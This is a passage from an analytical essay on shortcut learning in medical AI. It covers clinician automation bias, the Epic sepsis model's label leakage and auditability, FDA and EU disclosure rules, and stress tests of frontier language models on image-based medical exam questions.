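The biased models therefore lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Accuracy covers all three judgements about each patient, but only one of the three scores was biased, so accuracy on that condition alone probably fell by more than 11.3 points. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity. This would be expected if clinicians believed models that overdiagnose.

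The heatmaps should have warned clinicians about the shortcuts. Those for the biased pneumonia model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Those for the heart failure model highlighted body fat, as a co-author told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. But the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful benefit is still possible, since 7.2 points would be almost two-thirds of the loss. However, these heatmaps were unusually easy to criticise, and a shortcut spread over the whole image would produce a less suspicious heatmap.

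The participants were answering a survey, and clinicians might be more careful or more hurried with real patients. Two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased for some groups of patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians who knew this might have done better.

### Seeing the model's answer first

Doctors who see a model's answer before they have made up their minds may never form an independent view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated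 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share of correct ratings still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Wrong advice can mislead doctors even when it comes from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy with either label, so at least part of the problem is that doctors anchor on whatever answer they are given.

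A study of skin disease with nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, had more encouraging results. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more often. But the study's own paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports that when the AI was wrong, both physicians and lay people did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

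Hospitals could therefore ask doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the model's. This takes some time, but it seems to be one of the easier ways to protect the first premise. It won't work for a model that determines which patients a doctor looks at, such as a sepsis alarm, because the doctor may have no opinion about a patient until the alarm goes off.

### When the doctor is wrong too

Even a clinician's independent view doesn't help if it is wrong about the same patients as the model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a model's help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those and ended up with the model's wrong answer in 93.

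In 81 of the 93 readings, the diagnosis made without AI had also been wrong, so the pathologists had no correct diagnosis of their own to set against the model's. Only 12 readings went from right without AI to wrong with it. The 93 readings are therefore weaker evidence of severe automation bias than they first appear.

Shortcut errors might be easier to catch in this respect. A model that relies on the triangle can miss an obvious pneumonia because the triangle is absent, and a doctor who looked at the lungs would see it at once. But doctors and models can share a bias. Jenna Wiens, a co-author of the 2023 trial, gives the example of a model trained on data in which women are underdiagnosed with heart failure. The model could learn that women have a lower risk. Doctors who underdiagnose women in the same way would see nothing odd in the model's low scores for them.

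### Why one shortcut error looks like any other

Suppose a doctor is right about whether a patient has pneumonia 73% of the time, as in the 2023 trial, a model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 31.6% of patients, and the model will be right in 77% of those disagreements, so a doctor who always defers to it is behaving sensibly.

Now take a group of patients for whom the shortcut fails, so the model is right only 30% of the time. When the doctor and the model disagree about these patients, the doctor is right 86% of the time and should usually overrule the model. But the doctor would have to know that the patient belongs to such a group, and a single case gives little sign of it. A high pneumonia score for an 82-year-old is unremarkable because old people often get pneumonia. Even a score that turns out to be wrong is unremarkable, because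 every model makes mistakes. The pattern shows only when someone compares many mistakes and sees that the patients were all over 80.

The clinicians in the 2023 trial saw only three biased cases each, so they had little chance to find a pattern. Vinas and colleagues gave doctors a much better chance. In their first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered whatever their label. The doctors learned right away whether each patient had recovered.

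The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

Doctors missed the error partly because following the labels made them seem true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them got the drug. To find the error, a doctor would have had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately among treated and untreated patients. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors missed that too. They did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study, according to DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026).

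The experiment used an invented disease, so doctors couldn't apply their medical knowledge, but the feedback was immediate and complete. In a hospital, the correct diagnosis may become clear only weeks later, when the patient is under another doctor's care, or not at all, so finding such a pattern usually requires pooling records from many patients.

### Getting doctors to overrule a model

Some doctors give up a right answer when an AI disagrees. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated on their own whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assisted assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. But the 560 assessments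 presumably include many in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Training physicians in AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Some received error-free suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether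 untrained physicians would have done worse.

Displaying uncertainty did help in a later trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

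The rating for each case was the average from three language models of different families. This rating can expose an error that the other models don't share, such as one that researchers have inserted by hand. It might not expose a shortcut, because models trained on similar data can learn the same one, in which case the light would be green. A model's own confidence could be an even worse guide, because a cue such as the side marker in the COVID-19 study can push a score close to certainty.

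Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians who had to choose treatments for acute respiratory failure. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the researchers had marked for hiding.

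| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a hidden prediction was not evidence for or against the condition, but some may still have read it as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Clinicians who had used AI tools before recovered their full accuracy. Their experience with AI may not be the reason, since they were also older and more likely to be physicians.

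Even this partial success required the true diagnoses, which the researchers used to decide which predictions to hide. If a hospital could identify a model's errors that reliably, it would have little need for clinicians to catch them.

### What a higher average shows

There is good evidence that doctors do better with a good model than alone. The standard model in the 2023 trial raised doctors' accuracy by up to 4.4 percentage points. In the lung pathology trial, 477 readings were wrong without AI but right with it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with their usual resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

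These gains matter to patients, but they don't show that doctors catch the model's errors. A doctor who is right 73% of the time and simply copies a model that is right 90% of the time will improve by 17 points and catch nothing. It is more informative to compare the doctor and model together with the model alone:

joint accuracy = model's accuracy + errors caught − right answers overruled,

with each term as a share of all cases. In Everett's trial, doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. In the lung pathology trial, the model's predictions were right in 97.7% of readings, while the final diagnoses were right in only 91.3%. These figures imply that the pathologists corrected 26 wrong predictions but rejected about 370 right ones.

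Other studies have found the same weakness in the third premise. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. It also reports that highly trained experts are the most prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Doctors can therefore trust a model too much in some cases and too little in others.

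It would be a mistake for hospitals to remove the doctor because of such comparisons. They measure the model's accuracy on test cases, and if a shortcut works in those cases, the model will look better than it is. The doctor's disagreement would be much more valuable with patients for whom the shortcut fails.

The best evidence of doctors catching errors comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of a language model called AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented content, in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted these, and their assessments with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall. But doctors can check some invented content against the patient's file, as when AMIE described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report didn't mention. The same check wouldn't reveal that a pneumonia score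 of 0.92 came from a triangle in the image, because the score contradicts nothing in the file.

Clinicians may be more useful when they review the model itself instead of its output for one patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of recorded variables. One strong predictor of imminent death was a visit from a priest. A clinician who saw this in a list of inputs would know that staff or relatives call a priest when they already expect the patient to die, and that the prediction could fail if the pattern of visits changed. Clinicians couldn't work this out from a single patient's risk score. They would need the list of inputs, which the company that owns a model may not provide.

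## What can outsiders check when a commercial model is kept secret?

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

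Researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's own documents give a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold Michigan had chosen, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. More important for a hospital that hopes for early warning, of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model picked out only 183 (7%) whom doctors hadn't treated promptly with antibiotics, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

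Epic replied that the threshold was low and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't change the AUROC.

Singh blamed the way Epic had built the model. As Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing records to decide which past patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh objected that Epic's figures were based on a definition of little use to hospitals or patients, but didn't call the figures wrong.

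### Scores before and after doctors act

If the model partly follows what doctors do, its scores should predict sepsis less accurately when researchers count only those from before the doctors acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They compared three cut-off times, taking each patient's highest score up to each one.

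Suppose a patient has scores of 2 and 3 in the morning. At 11:00 a doctor orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, and at 11:20 the score is 9. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 13:00, and the score peaks at 30 the next day. The highest score is therefore 30 over the whole stay, 9 before the patient met the criteria, and 3 before the doctor ordered the test. Michigan's alert threshold was 6, so the model counts as catching this case if the evaluation uses scores from the whole stay or from before the criteria were met, but not if it uses only scores from before the order.

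The researchers counted four kinds of order as signs of treatment: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders was placed before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
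| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, which is about what the hospital would get by picking patients at random.

The likely cause is label leakage through doctors' orders. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually order because they already suspect an infection. Becker's Hospital Review quotes Jenna Wiens, a co-author, as suspecting that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers counted only scores from before the blood culture, which doctors may order when their suspicion is strong. It fell only to 0.61 when they used the order for fluids as the cut-off, but fewer than a third of sepsis patients had such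 an order, so this cut-off removed fewer scores.

A rival explanation is that any model has less data early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient's record contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when the criteria were met. To check this explanation, Kamran and colleagues divided patients into five groups by the number of orders available. The model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51.

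The comparison model's drop of 0.09 can't come from orders it never received. The Epic model dropped by 0.15, so early, sparse data may account for more than half of its drop, and its reliance on doctors' actions for the remaining 0.06. Kamran and colleagues conclude that both causes probably contributed.

The scoring method may have lowered both models' results too. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, long enough for about 258 scores, and apparently only the highest counted. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, after about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis therefore had many more chances to get a high score, and could outrank those with sepsis even if the model was of some use. This makes 0.47 better evidence that the published accuracy was misleading than that the early scores contained no information.

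### A formula simple enough to read

The model that caused all this trouble is a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model in medicine. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

log odds of sepsis = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

"Penalised" means that training keeps the weights small unless a larger one clearly improves the fit. If x₁ is 1 for patients with an antibiotic order and 0 for everyone else, and w₁ is 1.1 (an invented number), then the order triples the predicted odds. A doctor who saw this in the formula would know what to worry about, just as Caruana and colleagues did when they saw the asthma term in their pneumonia model. The formula was simple enough for outsiders to follow, but they couldn't see it because it was proprietary.

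Epic disputes that the formula was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that its customers' administrators could see "the full mathematical formula and model inputs" on their own systems, and that a customer website had accuracy measurements and information on training. So some users could inspect the model, but patients, the public and researchers at hospitals without Epic's software could not. The Michigan researchers nevertheless complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". A customer who reads such a document still can't tell from it whether the model works at another hospital, and can't discuss it publicly with other readers if the terms forbid this.

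Reading the formula wouldn't have replaced Kamran's test either. A weight shows how much an order raises one patient's score. Finding out how much of the AUROC depends on such orders requires patient records, which show how often doctors place them, how early, and for whom.

### Epic's reply and the second version

After the 2024 study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the same model had reported that patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. These claims don't contradict the findings on accuracy, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion could still save time, for instance by prompting a colleague. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the warnings.

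The 44% figure is less convincing. It comes from comparing patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who look harder for sepsis will find milder cases. Death rates among recorded cases would then fall even if no patient did better.

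The model's accuracy was also low outside Michigan. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled eleven sets of results for the model's first version and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual results ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Two of the eleven come from Michigan and overlap in time, so they aren't independent. Among the hospitals that supplied the other nine, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses were more common, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

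Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a current international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The study applied a time cut-off like Kamran's, at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

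| AUROC of second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The second version beat the first at all four and lost very little performance at the earlier cut-off. This improvement suggests that publishing the earlier failure did some good. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

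The new results also have a weakness that changing the cut-off wouldn't fix. The researchers applied Sepsis-3 so that a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, which meant that patients with untreated sepsis were counted as not having it. A model can therefore score well by predicting what doctors are about to do, and signs of their concern, such as more frequent checks by nurses, may appear in the record before the first order. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out untreated cases. They also tested the model while it was sending alerts, which could have prompted some of the orders used to identify sepsis, though the share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the model was introduced.

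Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with alerts by silently running a locally trained copy on 198,494 hospital visits in the Boston area. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It didn't drop when they counted only scores from before the order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the order for lactate. That fall is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that there was no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. But a measure of precision rose at the lactate cut-off, so the mix of patients may have changed as well.

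Two teams with the same kind of access can also reach very different conclusions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per patient, but averaged 0.62 when they tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The first method uses only the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis but the whole stay for everyone else, so it relies on knowing when sepsis will begin. The second is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert. In studies by Wong's and Dutta's teams, locally trained copies did better on hourly or similar measures, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.86.

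The second version is also harder to interpret. It adds up the results of many small decision trees and has 66 input features, according to Tuttle and colleagues. A customer could have looked up the weight for antibiotics in the first version, but in the second, the effect of antibiotics depends on which branch a patient follows in each tree.

### What each level of access allows

Auditors may have access to only a model's scores, to its scores, documentation and training data, or to the complete model. Each level of access allows checks that the previous one doesn't.

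| Access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, with the hospital's own records | Weak results for recorded groups, or before a given time | The input responsible, and groups that nobody recorded |
| Documentation and training data | A faulty label, a suspicious input, a cue linked to the label | Whether the finished model uses the cue |
| Full model | The effect of any input they think to change, and every term of a simple model | Unsuspected cues in a complex model |

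#### Scores only

Kamran's team knew the general type of formula the model used, but its main test relied on stored scores and the times of orders. Auditors who have detailed records to compare with the scores can therefore learn more than a single average. The results showed at which order the model's accuracy fell, but not which order influenced the model. The team could do this work because its own hospital was a customer. A patient, a journalist or a hospital still deciding whether to buy would have neither the scores nor the records.

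#### Documentation and training data

Documents can expose a problem before anyone runs the model. A doctor who reads that sepsis "begins" when a clinician orders treatment can predict that an early warning system trained on this definition will give its warnings late. A doctor can also spot trouble in a list of inputs that includes antibiotics or visits by a priest. But these checks work only if the company describes its model accurately and in enough detail. "Laboratory data", for example, could mean the result of a test or just the fact that someone ordered it, which records only that person's suspicion.

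Auditors who have the training data don't have to rely on the description. They can look for cues that are more common among sick patients, and for patients who appear in both the training and test sets. DeGrave and colleagues could find the faults in COVID-19 models because the X-rays were public. Hospital records are rarely public, but the reason is patient privacy, not trade secrecy. Even when auditors find a cue in the data, that doesn't prove the model relies on it.

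#### The full model

An auditor with a working copy of the model can add an antibiotic order to a patient's record, run the model again and see whether the score jumps. This tests only the cues the auditor has thought of.

Such a test requires only permission to submit altered records, not access to the model's internals. If the model is a logistic regression, however, the test can reveal the whole formula. Raising input x₁ by one unit changes the log odds by exactly w₁, the input's weight, so an auditor can work out a model with n inputs from n + 1 runs, one for a starting record and one for each input. This assumes that the auditor knows the inputs, can change them separately and sees an unrounded probability. A company that wants to protect a simple formula therefore has a reason to restrict tests that would be very useful for finding shortcuts.

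### What US device files disclose

A buyer without access to the model might turn to the regulator's files. Epic released its first sepsis model without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so there was no file to read. Many other medical models go through the FDA, mostly by a route called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but doesn't require a trial on patients.

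In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured accuracy, which can be high even when a model relies on a shortcut. Only nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup.

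These counts are probably somewhat low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and automated searches of publications, which will miss a trial that uses a different product name. The FDA also receives reports that the public can't see. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence doesn't prove poor oversight, but without that evidence hospitals can't judge for themselves.

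The summaries often omit the facts that someone looking for a shortcut would want first. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. About 82% didn't give the number of sites that supplied the test data, 53% gave no sample size and 95.5% didn't describe the patients' demographics. If a summary doesn't say whether the ill and the healthy patients came from the same hospitals, a reader can't judge whether the hospital was a confounder. The share of summaries that compared performance across demographic groups did rise, from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards.

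#### Do untested devices fail more often?

Outsiders can use recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, as a rough test of whether thin evidence matters. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
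|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for other differences. For a typical radiology device, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if there was a clinical study and 4.9% if there wasn't. The uncertainty ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, mostly overlap.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found a clearer link in an earlier study of 950 devices, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They estimated that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware, which was the factor most strongly linked to recalls in the analysis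 by Ren and colleagues. If makers of scanners and monitors are also less likely to report a clinical study, hardware would explain part of the link that Lee and colleagues found.

Neither study provides much information about shortcuts. The recalls Lin and colleagues list are for problems such as low batteries, faulty locks, noise that could damage hearing and software that displayed the wrong patient's scan. One product had low sensitivity, which a shortcut or many other faults could cause. A shortcut usually causes no malfunction that staff would see and report, so a clean recall record isn't evidence that a model is free of shortcuts.

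### Disclosure rules in late 2026

US rules on health-record software come closest to requiring what the sepsis researchers wanted. Since January 2025, companies that supply predictive tools with federally certified record software have had to show users 31 facts about each tool, including its inputs, how the company chose the training data, and which validity and fairness tests it ran. The rules provide access to documentation but not to the training data or the formula, and they help a customer's staff more than the public. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed abolishing these "model card" requirements as part of a deregulation package. A hospital that wants the information is therefore safer requiring it in the contract.

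A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA's guidance recommends that such software explain its logic, data and validation in plain language, so a company has some incentive to be open. In 2022 the agency listed alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis among the software it regulates. In January 2026 it replaced that guidance with a more permissive version, which spares from regulation, for example, some tools that give a single recommendation where only one makes clinical sense. An exempt tool has no FDA file, so outsiders depend on what the company tells its users.

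The European Union's AI Act goes further. Providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices, must document how they built and tested the system and tell users about its accuracy and known limits. National authorities can demand the training and test data, and the source code if everything else proves insufficient. The authorities must keep what they learn confidential, and hospitals and independent researchers get no similar right to demand it. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

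### Trade secrets

Companies have a reasonable argument for secrecy. Epic built its first sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters, but the finished model is a list of weights that a competitor could quickly copy. If anyone could use the list, there would be less reason to pay for the work behind it. Lenders can also argue that applicants who know the formula could change the inputs without becoming any more likely to repay.

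Buyers could have learned much of what was wrong with the sepsis model without seeing its weights. The definition of onset, the list of inputs and the accuracy before treatment would have been enough to warn them, and none of these would let a competitor rebuild the model. An editorial published with the 2021 study, and summarised by Fierce Healthcare, recommends roughly this for more complex models. Developers should either publish the performance, the variables and the settings in which they obtained the results, or provide code and data on request. For checks that need the formula, a company could give access to auditors bound to confidentiality. The public would then have to trust the auditors, which is a drawback, but a smaller one than having to trust the seller.

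Singh goes further and wants more open-source models, which any hospital can test and switch off if they prove useless. That would remove the legal obstacle, but hospitals would still have to do the testing. According to Epic, its customers could already look up the sepsis formula on their own systems, and hundreds of hospitals were using the model before the Michigan team published its test. The same editorial therefore urges health systems to employ data scientists who can evaluate the models they buy.

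## Do medical language models that explain their answers still use shortcuts?

The Epic sepsis model makes one prediction from a fixed list of inputs. Doctors and patients now also ask medical questions of general language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, which write answers by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Many also accept images. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini correctly answered 97.4% of a set of US medical licensing exam questions.

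Such a score is harder to check for shortcuts than a classifier's. Companies disclose little about the training data of general models, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model has already seen the test questions and their answers. General models also have no single label that a cue could be correlated with. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses into five categories, including decision support, note writing and patient communication. A cue that is relevant in one category can be a shortcut in another.

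Language models can explain their answers in plain words, which would make hidden shortcuts easy to find if the explanations were accurate. The evidence so far is that recent models still use some shortcuts and that their explanations don't reliably reveal them, although some of the most striking results are due more to badly written exam questions than to the models.

### Removing the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six models in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using multiple-choice questions from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). Each question pairs a short text with one or more medical images. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The accuracies below come from the 2025 preprint.

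The researchers first removed the images. Random guessing would answer about 25% of the *JAMA* questions and 20% of the *NEJM* questions correctly.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA*, with image | 86.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| *JAMA*, no image | 82.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| *NEJM*, with image | 80.9 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
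| *NEJM*, no image | 67.6 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 37.3 |

(The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40% even with images.)

GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on the *JAMA* questions. Clinicians who rated the questions for the study judged most of them solvable from the text, so the small drop isn't necessarily a fault in the model. A good doctor or a good model can often name a disease from the patient's history.

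The researchers therefore picked 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed should be impossible to answer without the image. The text is often just "What is the diagnosis?" They also altered the answer options, and for 40 questions they replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. Random guessing would score 20% in every row.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
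|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With image | 66.3 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 46.3 |
| With image, options reordered | 70.9 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 46.9 |
| With image, all wrong options replaced | 90.9 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| No image | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 33.7 | 3.4 |
| No image, options reordered | 32.0 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 0.6 |
| No image, one wrong option now "Unknown" | 42.9 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 42.3 | 4.6 |
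| No image, all wrong options replaced | 20.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| 40 questions, original image | 83.3 | 80.8 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 36.7 |
| 40 questions, swapped image | 51.7 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 41.7 |

To see how far above chance 37.7% is, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)c, so

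k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

For GPT-5 without the image, k is (0.377 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 22%. With the image, k is 58%. So without the image, GPT-5 did as well as if it knew the answers to more than a fifth of the questions and guessed the rest.

### What the altered questions show

A model could beat chance on these questions by remembering them, since many are available online, or by picking up clues in the options. Replacing all four wrong options with options from other questions brought accuracy without the image down to about chance, so the useful information was in the original combination of options. But the replacement would both remove the clues and stop a model from recognising a familiar question, so we can't tell from this test which of the two the models were using.

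When the image was included, the same replacement raised accuracy to between 84% and 93%. This is unsurprising, because unrelated options are easier for both doctors and models to rule out. But Gu and colleagues count the rise against a model in their overall robustness score.

The evidence that models rely on the order of the options is weak. Without the image, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly after the options were reordered, o3 eleven fewer and Gemini seven fewer. The preprint's text describes a drop in every model, but its table shows none for o4-mini. With the image, most models did slightly better after reordering. Differences this small could be partly due to chance.

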